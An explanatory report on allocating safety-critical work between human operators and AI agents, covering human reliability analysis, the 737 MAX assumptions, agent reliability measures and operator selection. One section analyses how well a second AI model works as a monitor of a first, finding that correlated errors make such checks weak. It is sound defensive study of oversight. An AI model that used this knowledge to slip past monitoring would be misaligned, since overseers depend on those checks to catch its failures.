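In the first experiment, with 200 participants, the exchange rate was about 3.5, so a worker's enjoyment had to rise by 35 points to make up for a 10-point disadvantage in accuracy. The other 600 participants also knew how much was at stake, and their rate was 3.0 for low stakes and 6.1 for high stakes. Performance was the main consideration, especially where mistakes would be serious, but enjoyment also counted. This fits de Winter and Dodou's view fairly well, although the projects were imaginary and the participants were not engineers.

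### Experiments on people working with AI

If people and machines simply added their strengths, a team of the two should beat either alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) tested this for generative AI by pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each step. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

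People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the team did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The same researchers had found the same pattern in 2024 with mostly older kinds of AI.

How well a team of a person and an AI performs depends a lot on which of them is stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the breakdown from the 2024 analysis. The team beat its stronger member by 0.46 when that was the person, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a case in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the team 69%. The people were worse at the task and also poor at judging when to trust the AI, so their corrections introduced more errors than they removed.

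People still catch some of the AI's mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items in a mixed set of tasks. Always choosing the correct judgement would therefore have raised the AI's score by 8.9 percentage points, but simply combining the two sets of judgements raised it by 0.4. Nearly all the possible gain was lost for lack of a way to tell when to trust the person over the AI.

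One result from Vaccaro and colleagues is more favourable to Fitts. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task than when both worked on all of it. This supports dividing the work in some way, but it may only mean that tasks with clear parts are easier to share, since the researchers did not assign tasks to the two arrangements at random. The results also vary greatly between experiments, few of which resemble work in a control room.

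Supervising an agent is closer to what Bainbridge had in mind. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they corrected only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

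Frequent use of AI agents did not help people find the defects, but programming skill apparently did. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Bainbridge would expect this, because checking work requires the ability to do it.

Visible failures made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct piece of work came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after adjusting for difficulty. A supervisor whose attention lapses after one success would be of little use in overseeing an agent that is nearly always right.

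Comparing scores can even lead a designer to choose the wrong machine. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) studied machines that act without anyone reviewing their choices. In their model, the person and the machine each see only some of the facts. The person hands over a decision when they judge, from the facts they can see, that the machine is likely to do better.

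An invented case shows what can go wrong. An operator has to set a valve and can see whether a leak is small or large, but not the pressure. The machine measures the pressure but not the size of the leak. All four combinations of leak size and pressure are equally common, and the penalty for a mistake is the square of the error.

| Leak | Pressure | Right setting | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
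| Small | High | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Small | Low | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Large | High | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Large | Low | 40 | 30 | 40 |

Machine A has the lowest average loss of any possible machine working alone, at 500. For small leaks, the operator always chooses 20 and makes no error. For large leaks, the operator's best guess is 60, with a loss of 400. Machine A's loss is 500 in both cases, so the operator never uses it, and the pair's average loss is 200.

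Machine B does badly when tested alone, with an average cost of 1,000, because it ignores small leaks. But the operator deals with those without help and hands over every large one, which machine B always gets right, so the cost for the pair is zero. Greenwood and colleagues proved that there is no limit to how large the advantage of the best partner over the best solo performer can be. They also proved that finding the best partner is computationally hard in general, but found efficient methods for several kinds of problem.

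### The regulator's review of the literature

Dickerson and colleagues, the NRC staff who doubted whether methods from 1983 still suit modern control rooms, searched for better methods than the list and published the results in December 2025. In their account, allocation begins by asking whether complete automation is mandatory, for safety or some other reason, and whether it is achievable. *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper with early findings from a review of the same subject, adds that if the answer to either question is no, designers must divide the work.

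Both questions are about the machine. People are considered only when full automation is unnecessary or impossible, which is very close to the habit Bainbridge criticised. The questions are also of little help with an AI agent, for which full automation may often be achievable but not mandatory.

The reviewers searched three databases with 64 keywords and removed duplicates, which left 8,729 sources. They cut these to 2,088 by reading titles and to 638 by reading abstracts, then read the remaining texts. Reference lists supplied another 44 suitable sources, and the final set contained 123. They left out research on driving, which they considered too unlike the control of a nuclear plant. They also skipped any keyword that produced more than 1,000 results, giving "function allocation" and "levels of automation" as examples of topics that broad, and counted on the reference lists to recover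 what this missed. The percentages below therefore describe their sample better than the whole field.

About 39% of the sources used qualitative methods, which describe possible arrangements and rely largely on expert judgement. Another 27% mixed qualitative and quantitative methods, 24% used quantitative methods alone, and the rest fitted none of these groups. Quantitative methods did not become significantly more common over the years, and designers still have no agreed way to calculate how to divide work between people and machines.

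The sources agreed more about what to recommend. Of the 123 sources, 111 discussed how to keep people involved, and all 111 favoured dynamic allocation, in which tasks move between person and machine during the work. In one example, a robot takes on more of an assembly job when its human partner slows down or makes too many errors, and gives the tasks back when the partner recovers. Most of the literature also favoured moderate automation, at about levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale. Onnasch and colleagues had doubted that a middle level is best, because in their data each further step in automation seemed to improve normal performance but reduce safety after a breakdown.

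Nearly all the sources that discussed keeping people involved recommended that a person make the decisions when the risks are high. Dickerson and colleagues attribute this to machines' lack of judgement and expertise. The forecasting and medical results of 2026 weaken that explanation. There may still be good reasons to leave the decision to a person, but they would have to hold even if the person is not better at making it.

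### What is left to decide when both can do the job

In 2014, the aerospace engineers Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett proposed five requirements for a good allocation. Each person or machine must be able to perform each function it is given, and must also be able to perform all of its functions together. The arrangement must require only reasonable teamwork, must suit the way the work changes over time, and should result from a deliberate decision. The Fitts list helps with the first requirement but hardly at all with the others. For example, if an operator and an AI agent can both work out which cooling loop is leaking, the choice between them depends on things the list leaves out.

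Comparing abilities does not settle how much authority a machine should have. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish what a machine can do without help from what it may do without permission. NASA, for example, gave early Mars rovers little freedom to act on their own and had a large team of engineers direct them in detail, because a mistake would have been so expensive. An agent in a plant might be free to read every instrument but need the operator's approval to start a pump. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) observes that people often tell an agent what result they want without saying which decisions they mean to keep. Asking for approval at every step does not solve this, because the requests become a burden, and approval means little from someone who lacks the time or knowledge to judge.

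Accountability stays with people whatever the machine can do. Bradshaw and colleagues write that only people answer for the consequences and decide how much authority to delegate. An operator can therefore be responsible for a decision they had no real chance to influence. If the plant's owner wants the operator to answer for the cooling, the operator needs enough information and time to overrule the agent. If that is impossible, the responsibility belongs with whoever put the agent in charge.

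The main drawback of coordination is usually the time it takes. Suppose that opening the valves and starting the pump takes 15 of the 30 minutes, and that the agent spends 10 minutes on the diagnosis before calling the operator. The operator then has five minutes to understand a problem that the agent could not solve. It might be better to call the operator at the start, or never. Mirsky and colleagues describe older research on adjustable autonomy that makes this calculation explicitly, weighing the quality of each party's decision against the delay and the other drawbacks of a handover. *READY or Not* (2026) takes a similar approach to testing. It rates a particular combination of people and AI by its reliability, its running cost and the supervision it needs, rather than certifying the agent alone.

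Finally, differences in the strength of the evidence for each candidate can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose long experience supports the estimate that operators fail to start the cooling once in 100 attempts, and the agent's true failure rate is once in 1,000. If the agent has completed 150 scenarios that experts accept as realistic, without a failure, the statistics support only the claim that it fails less than about once in 50, at 95% confidence. An analyst limited to this evidence would have to choose the operator, even though the agent fails a tenth as often.

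## How safety analyses take credit for a human action

Real losses of cooling are too rare to show how often operators fail to respond, so an analyst who needs a failure rate, such as one in 100 attempts, has to estimate it. Because starting the backup cooling is a credited human action, the NRC expects an applicant to show that it is feasible and reliable.

### Whether there is enough time

The NRC's feasibility test compares the time available for an action with the time the crew requires to complete it. The time available is how long the plant can go without the action, which engineers calculate from the way the accident develops. Analysts estimate the time required from a written sequence of actions, taking each step separately and including mental steps such as diagnosis. Their estimates can come from interviews with operators, past events, trials on mock-ups, computer models of behaviour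 or panels of experts. The analysts then add a margin and explain why it is large enough.

For the invented plant, the result might look like this.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge the alarm | 1 |
| Find the procedure | 2 |
| Work out which loop is leaking | 5 |
| Have a colleague walk to the valve and open it | 14 |
| Start the pump and confirm that it is running | 1 |
| **Time required** | **23** |
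| Margin, because the slowest crew in a simulator took 27 minutes | 5 |
| **Total** | **28** |
| **Time available** | **30** |

The action narrowly passes. The analyst may count only on alarms, displays and controls that would still work during the accident. If the leak could also disable a pressure sensor, the operator would have to compare flows instead. The diagnosis might then take nine minutes, which would bring the total to 32 minutes, and the action would fail. It would also fail if calling someone in to open the valve took more than two minutes. The designers could protect the sensor, fit a motor to the valve or automate the whole action.

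An operator who has enough time can still choose the wrong loop, so the risk calculation needs a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task on one occasion.

### Building a probability from steps

The best-known way to estimate the probability of a human error is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann (1980) described it for the NRC in a draft of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and Sandia National Laboratories' final edition followed in 1983. The handbook is also meant to help readers recognise equipment, procedures and working practices that make mistakes more likely.

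An analyst using THERP breaks the task into steps and draws them as a tree, with a success branch and a failure branch at each step. The analyst assigns each step a nominal error probability, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, poor displays or inexperience, and then combines the probabilities. In the invented figures below, stress doubles every error probability.

| Step | Nominal probability of error | Adjusted for stress |
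|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Choose the right procedure | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Identify the sound loop | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Open the valve and start the pump | 0.0015 | 0.003 |

The chance that every step succeeds is 0.999 × 0.998 × 0.996 × 0.997, or about 0.99, so the operator fails about once in 100 attempts. An analyst may reduce the estimated failure rate if someone is likely to notice and correct a mistake in time.

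### When the checker repeats the mistake

Suppose a supervisor checks the operator's work and, working alone, would also fail once in 100 attempts. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a joint failure once in 10,000 attempts, but only if their mistakes are unrelated. In practice both look at the same displays and follow the same procedure, and the supervisor may trust a colleague who is usually right. Dependence is the degree to which one failure makes another more likely.

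THERP has five levels of dependence. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) lists the formulas, in which p is the chance that the checker would fail if working alone. The last two columns of the table apply them to the operator and supervisor, with p = 0.01.

| Dependence | Formula | Chance that the checker fails after the operator has failed | Chance that both fail |
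|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

All five are versions of one expression:

chance that the checker fails after the operator has failed = a + (1 − a) × p

Here a is the degree of dependence, which is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. It is as if the checker automatically repeated the mistake in a fraction a of cases and worked independently in the rest. So once there is any dependence, making the checker more reliable helps little. If training reduced the supervisor's own failures to one in 1,000, the joint probability under low dependence would fall only from 0.0006 to 0.0005. It would probably help more to have the supervisor diagnose the leak from separate instruments before hearing the operator's answer.

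The analyst chooses a level by judging how closely the two tasks are related in function, place and time. That choice can change the joint probability a hundredfold, but Yang and Park point out that the five values never had a documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park have begun to estimate a from experiments. They used records of students raising the power of a simulated reactor from 2% to 50%, because professional operators rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator. For each pair of actions, they calculated what share of failures at the earlier action were followed by a failure at the later one, then corrected for the later action's ordinary error rate. Their eight examples range from about 20% to 100%, all well above the values for low and moderate dependence.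 These results are preliminary because each estimate depends on only one or two double failures among 12 to 16 students. The examples also include only pairs with at least one double failure, which pushes the figures up.

### How well the estimates predict real crews

Methods like THERP belong to the field of human reliability analysis (HRA). In *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014), thirteen teams of analysts used various methods, several derived from THERP, to predict how licensed crews would perform in simulated accidents. Fourteen crews then faced the accidents in a full-scale simulator in Halden, Norway. The staff who analysed the crews' performance had not seen the predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before they saw the crews' results.

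One accident was a burst steam generator tube, which the NRC uses as an example of a difficult diagnosis. When the radiation monitors worked, every crew found and isolated the damaged steam generator in time. When the monitors on the clean side had failed, 7 of the 14 crews did not.

Many teams underestimated how often crews would fail at the hardest actions. One team, using a simplified version of THERP, estimated a failure probability of 0.025 for an action that every crew failed. It had assumed that diagnosis ended once a crew entered the emergency procedures, but the crews had to keep interpreting the plant's condition while they followed the steps.

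The methods also disagreed with one another. Even without the highest and lowest prediction for each action, estimates for the same action differed by a factor of up to 100 in the burst-tube scenarios, and by a factor of ten or slightly more in scenarios where the plant lost its feedwater. No method was consistently high or low, so a regulator cannot rely on any one of them for cautious estimates.

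Fourteen crews are too few to confirm a low failure rate, though they can reveal a high one. Even if none of them fails, the 90% range for the true probability of failure runs from 0.0001 to 0.13. That range includes both the invented estimate of 0.01 for the backup cooling and an estimate ten times as high. The researchers therefore gave more weight to whether the methods ranked the actions correctly and identified the right difficulties.

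The feedwater scenarios also tested dependence. In the harder one, two of the three steam generator level readings were wrong, and crews were too busy trying to restore feedwater to question them. Seven of ten crews failed to start feed and bleed before the steam generators dried out. Most analysts used the THERP approach to dependence and gave these crews a high chance of failing again, but all seven started feed and bleed before the core was damaged. Seven crews are too few to show that dependence was low, but they probably recovered because the plant kept changing, which gave them new information. Analysts usually ask whether two actions involve the same crew, procedure and location, but not what the crew learns between the two actions.

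A second study, described in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014), looked at whether the differences came from the methods or from the people using them. Nine teams of analysts visited an American plant and predicted how its crews would perform. Each of four methods was used by two teams, and the ninth team used a hybrid. Four crews then worked through the scenarios on the plant's training simulator. All four crews failed the hardest action, three failed the next hardest, and none failed the other two.

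Most teams ranked the actions in roughly the right order, and those using the same method usually came within a factor of ten of each other. But many again underestimated the hardest action, and the teams disagreed about how often a crew fails at the easiest one, when conditions are good. Much of the variation came from decisions that the methods leave to the analyst, such as which procedure steps to include in the timing. Some methods convert the time available directly into a probability, so a small difference in the estimated time can greatly change the result. The full report, *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), notes that the two studies largely agreed about the strengths and weaknesses of the methods.

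These estimates are therefore more useful for deciding which actions need attention than for stating how safe a plant is. They tend to be too low for the most difficult actions, which can make a plant look safer than it is.

### The pilots in the 737 MAX analysis

A safety analysis can also assume that people will respond correctly, without estimating the probability that they will. Boeing did this for the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the 737 MAX. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. One faulty sensor could trigger it, and it could act again five seconds after a pilot had corrected it.

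Boeing classified unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". This classification determined how strict the system's safety requirements would be. It depended on the assumptions that pilots would easily recognise the resulting movement, correct it immediately without exceptional skill, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

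After two crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined these assumptions in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The report explains that Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would, but without simulating the sensor fault behind the movement. In real flights, a faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the two sides of the cockpit disagreed about speed and altitude.

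Three crews encountered the combination. The first, on a Lion Air flight in 2018, countered several movements and then switched off the stabiliser's motor. When they switched it back on, the problem returned, so they switched it off again and flew on, trimming the aircraft by hand. On the same aircraft's next flight, a different crew faced more than 20 automatic movements in six minutes and did not fully counter the last few. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

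In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. The NTSB did not analyse the pilots' actions in its report. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could produce and that the FAA develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had already concluded that existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

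The NRC's feasibility test prevents an analyst from counting on displays that an accident would disable. The 737 MAX analysis failed for a different reason. Its simulator test left out warnings that the accident added. Including them would have helped but might not have been enough, because one of the three real crews managed to land, and a trial with a few capable pilots could have ended the same way.

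### Measuring an agent instead of estimating

If an AI agent replaced the operator, testers could count its failures over many simulated leaks and time every run, instead of assembling a failure rate from separate steps. In the invented plant, an agent that answered instantly would save at most eight of the 23 minutes, because the colleague would still need 14 minutes to open the valve.

Two agents with the same average failure rate can fail in different ways, however. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of runs. Agent A has a 10% chance of failing on each run, whatever the leak, while agent B always fails at one leak in ten and never at the others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures the share of tasks that an agent completes on every repeated run. With ten runs of each leak, agent A would succeed on every run for about 35% of leaks and agent B for 90%.

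Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a related score:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2 × success rate on the task − 1)²

Agent A scores 0.64 and agent B scores 1. Agent B would be easier to use safely if designers could recognise the leaks it fails at and give them to a person. Otherwise, agent A would have an advantage, because it would probably succeed on a second attempt.

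Rabanser and colleagues applied twelve measures of this kind to 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting a minimum for each measure before testing and not combining the measures into one score. The same practice would suit a safety case, since good consistency does not make up for an occasional disastrous action.

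The measured rate applies only to the conditions tested, and the conditions that matter for an agent may differ from those that matter for people. THERP adjusts for stress, and control-room designers worry about fatigue. An agent does not get tired, but it may fail when a database returns its columns in a different order, a change that would hardly trouble a human operator. Rabanser and colleagues therefore test agents by rephrasing instructions, changing date formats and making tools time out. Test conditions taken from a handbook on human error would leave out most of these.

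A long task can also make a model less reliable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes self-conditioning, in which mistakes in the record of a model's earlier steps lead to more mistakes. Telling the model to check its work did not fully solve the problem. Keeping only the most recent steps in the record helped considerably, but this works only if the task does not depend on older information. An agent tracking a slow fall in pressure, for example, would need the old readings.

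Self-conditioning may matter less for newer agents. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites evidence that it disappears when models reason before they answer. In the paper's own experiments, however, inserting blocks of text into the record disrupted a model's count of its steps far more than its handling of each step. A burst of alarm messages also adds text, so it could make an agent lose its place, and operators' procedures often depend on knowing which step comes next. Trials of an agent would therefore need to include all the messages that a real leak would produce, just as the 737 MAX tests should have included all the alerts that pilots would get in a real failure.

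### Why a second copy is a weak check

Replacing the supervisor with a second copy of the agent would cost little. Suppose the agent fails once in 100 leaks. If its failures are random, as agent A's were, both copies fail together once in 10,000 leaks. If it always fails at the same kinds of leak, as agent B did, the second copy fails whenever the first does and so catches none of its failures. The dependence between copies can therefore range from zero to complete. Testers can measure it by giving both copies the same leaks and counting how often they fail together.

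A designer might hope to avoid the problem by using models from different developers. Published measurements of how their errors correlate can be compared directly with THERP. If two checkers have the same failure probability p and their errors have a correlation of r, then:

chance that one fails after the other has failed = r + (1 − r) × p

This is the THERP expression with r in place of a, so a correlation of 0.5 amounts to high dependence.

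*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, slightly above high dependence, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If the same correlation held for two agents that each fail once in 100 leaks, they would both fail about once in 180 leaks, compared with once in 10,000 if they were independent.

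Another way to express the problem is to ask how many independent judges would provide as much information as a group of n judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For the three models this comes to 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, counting the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and an unlimited number of models with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. By the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the set of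 questions.

Forecasting shows a similar difference. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough.

It remains unclear why language models make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. Accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As developers improve their models, a second model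 may therefore become less useful as a check on the first.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether the models' errors are correlated simply because the models fail on the same hard questions. Adjusting for difficulty produced almost no change in the correlation on their main set of questions, but they measured difficulty by how smaller models did, which may miss questions that are hard only for the best models. They also trained two copies of a small model that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different small models, so retraining the same model does not produce an independent checker either.

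Combining models of different ability reduces the correlation, which was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small one with freely available weights. But small models make more mistakes. A group of six leading and five small models reached 91.5% accuracy by majority vote, slightly less than the 93.3% that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached by themselves.

All these experiments used short written questions, and the models got at least 7% of them wrong, so the results cannot show how two agents would behave on a control task where each fails once in 1,000 attempts. People are not independent checkers either, which is why THERP has formulas for dependence. But a plant can make its supervisor more independent with separate instruments and a rule against discussing the diagnosis first. Separate instruments would also help two copies of an agent, but the copies would still share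 any mistakes they learned in training.

The crews in the feedwater scenario recovered after the plant's condition had changed and they had new information. A designer could apply the same principle to an agent by adding a check on the result of its action instead of a second diagnosis. In the invented plant, a simple device could check whether the water level in the reactor rises after the pump starts. If the level does not rise, the agent has probably chosen the leaking loop. Even with an instant diagnosis, the pump could not start before minute 15, and opening the other loop's valve and starting again would take the remaining 15 minutes. That leaves no margin, so the analysis could not take credit for the second attempt unless the designers fitted a motor to the valve.

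## Selecting operators for ability, health and trustworthiness

An estimate that operators fail once in 100 attempts applies to people who have already been selected. Before training a reactor operator or a pilot, employers usually test the applicant's abilities, check their fitness for work and look into their past. In 1951, Fitts and his colleagues credited controllers with good judgement, provided they had been properly selected and trained.

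### Aptitude tests

An aptitude test measures abilities that should help someone learn a job, such as reasoning or dividing attention between two tasks. Employers use it to exclude people who would probably fail the training or do the job badly. Its usefulness depends on its predictive validity, the correlation between test scores and later performance. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't predict performance at all, and 1 means they predict it exactly.

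For more than twenty years, psychologists relied on validity figures that Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) concluded that many of these figures were much too high. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the old and new estimates side by side. Validity also varies between workplaces, and in about nine in ten it should exceed the figure in the last column.

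| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end across workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (planned, standard questions) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample (doing part of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

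A later estimate for general mental ability is lower still, at 0.23.

Most of the disagreement is about range restriction. Employers can measure the job performance only of people they hired. If they hired the top scorers on a test, those people's scores vary less than the scores of all applicants, which weakens the correlation between scores and performance. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. When an employer hires the top-scoring half of applicants, the spread of scores among those hired is 0.60 of the spread among all applicants, and the adjustment raises the correlation by about 67%.

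But in about 80% of the studies, researchers gave the test to people who already had the job and had been chosen in some other way, such as by interview. The spread then shrinks much less. The equations that Sackett and colleagues used can be reduced to this:

remaining spread of test scores = √(1 − r² × (1 − s²))

Here r is the correlation between the test and the method the employer used, and s is the remaining spread of scores on that method. With r at 0.5, about the highest value they could find, and s at 0.60, the test scores keep 0.92 of their spread. The adjustment should then be only about 9%, but earlier researchers had applied the large adjustment to these studies too.

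Sackett and colleagues made no adjustment where they had no sound basis for one. Critics answer that this is also a subjective decision and lowers the estimate for mental ability. The criticism is fair, although based on the formula, the missing adjustment would probably be small in most such studies. The practical consequences are also smaller than they appear from the table, because employers rarely use one method alone. Average validity across every combination of one to five common methods fell only from 0.51 to 0.47.

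Results for pilots are similar. In 2019, ALMamari and Traynor pooled 118 groups of pilots, 93 of them military. Average validities ranged from 0.10 for tests of controlled attention to 0.34 for work samples. These figures are not adjusted for range restriction, so they probably understate how well the tests predict among applicants. Range restriction also affected *Expert Judgement as Integrative Signal in Multi-Stage Operational Selection* (Lager, Sorjonen and Melin, 2026), a study of trainee pilots who had already passed a demanding selection and mostly earned high grades, which left little variation to predict. Psychologists' ratings still helped to predict success in training, even though the candidates had already taken cognitive and operational tests.

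The best way to avoid range restriction is to admit everyone, which the US Army Air Forces nearly did in 1943. They waived the usual score requirements for 1,311 pilot cadets, and only 23% of them graduated from advanced flight training. After they restored the requirements, 63.4% graduated, according to Brookfield Aviation, a company citing the European Association for Aviation Psychology. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but none of the 150 cadets with the lowest scores graduated, which is hard to explain unless the test measured something that matters in flight training.

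### What a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 tells an employer

Suppose two applicants take a test and the employer hires the one with the higher score. If scores and performance both follow the usual bell curve, the chance that this was the better choice is:

chance that the higher scorer performs better = 1/2 + arcsin(validity) / π

The table also gives the average performance of people hired from the top tenth of scores. Performance is expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely applicants differ, and zero is the average applicant's performance.

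| Validity | Chance that the higher scorer performs better | Average performance of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 57% | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 63% | 0.70 |
| 0.51 | 67% | 0.90 |

An employer who hires a hundred people using a test whose scores correlate at 0.3 with job performance will get a noticeably better group than one who hires at random, but can infer very little about any one of them. About 29% of the people who score in the top tenth will perform worse than the average applicant. The correlation also can't be used to estimate how often anyone will start the wrong pump, because it compares people with one another and could be the same whether the whole group is good or bad at the task. Aptitude tests therefore contribute to a safety case mainly by improving the pool of candidates who enter training, where instructors can find out who has learned the job.

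### Can a benchmark serve as an aptitude test?

Employers test aptitude because most applicants cannot do the job yet. Sackett and colleagues point out that work samples and tests of job knowledge are no use with people who will learn the work after they are hired. A general test can be used instead because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Schmidt and Hunter report that mental ability has a correlation of 0.38 with performance on work samples and 0.48 with job knowledge. An applicant who is good at puzzles will therefore probably be better than average at learning to interpret a falling pressure reading.

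The closest equivalent for an AI model is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks that developers use to compare models. Whether a benchmark can predict work in a control room depends on its construct validity, meaning how well it measures what it is meant to measure. A person who can carry out a series of simple steps can normally also keep count of them, so few examiners would think to check for this. A model may lose count when someone adds text to its record, and a test of single steps would not reveal that weakness.

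Accuracy scores are also a poor substitute for measuring reliability, which Rabanser and colleagues found had improved much more slowly than accuracy. Jaffe and Sherburn's two measures gave very different estimates of how fast "research ability" is growing, even though both used the same set of attempts.

Range restriction adds to the difficulty. A plant's owner would probably consider only a few leading models, all with high scores. Even if benchmarks separate good models from bad ones across the whole market, they may be nearly useless for choosing among these, just as admission tests are poor at distinguishing among trainees who have all passed them.

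The owner does not have to rely on aptitude, because an agent that can do the job at all can attempt it on the day it arrives. Testers can give it simulated coolant leaks that same day. Sackett and colleagues found that even for people, measures designed for a particular job usually predict better than general ones. For an agent, a general benchmark is useful mainly as a low-effort way to eliminate models that are not worth a full trial.

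### Health, drugs and fatigue

Able people can still be unfit to work. The NRC has required nuclear plants to run fitness-for-duty programmes since 1989, as NRC's *Fitness for Duty* explains. NRC's *Performance objectives* (2008) requires plants to have reasonable assurance that workers avoid substance abuse and that nobody on duty is mentally or physically impaired "from any cause". Plants must also detect unfit workers early, keep illegal drugs and alcohol out of the workplace, and manage fatigue.

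The rules cover more than illegal drugs. A medical review officer, the doctor who interprets test results, may assess someone who is ill, injured, tired or taking prescribed medicine. The rules, as published on FindLaw, require such an assessment when a worker has a good medical explanation for a positive test but could still be impaired on duty. To prevent fatigue, the rules in the eCFR limit work to 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days, with some exceptions.

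Nuclear plants keep checking operators after hiring because their fitness can change. On 17 July 2025, a licensed reactor operator at Watts Bar in Tennessee took a random drug test. Two days later, before the result came back, the operator performed licensed duties. On 28 July the laboratory reported cocaine metabolites well above the federal limit, and the operator tested positive again two months later when trying to regain access. No supervisor had seen a reason to test the operator, so the plant might not have found out without the random test. Moltzen (2026) describes the case in *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* and reports that 1,174 workers failed tests in 2025, the most in five years.

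NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June, would lower the annual random testing rate for most plant employees from 50% of the workforce to 25%, but keep it at 50% for licensed operators, security staff and some others. If each selection is independent of earlier ones, a 50% rate gives each worker about a 39% chance of at least one test in a year, and a 25% rate gives about 22%. The NRC bases the change on some 35 years of results, in which employees tested positive much less often than contractors. New York State objected that the agency had not properly analysed the effects.

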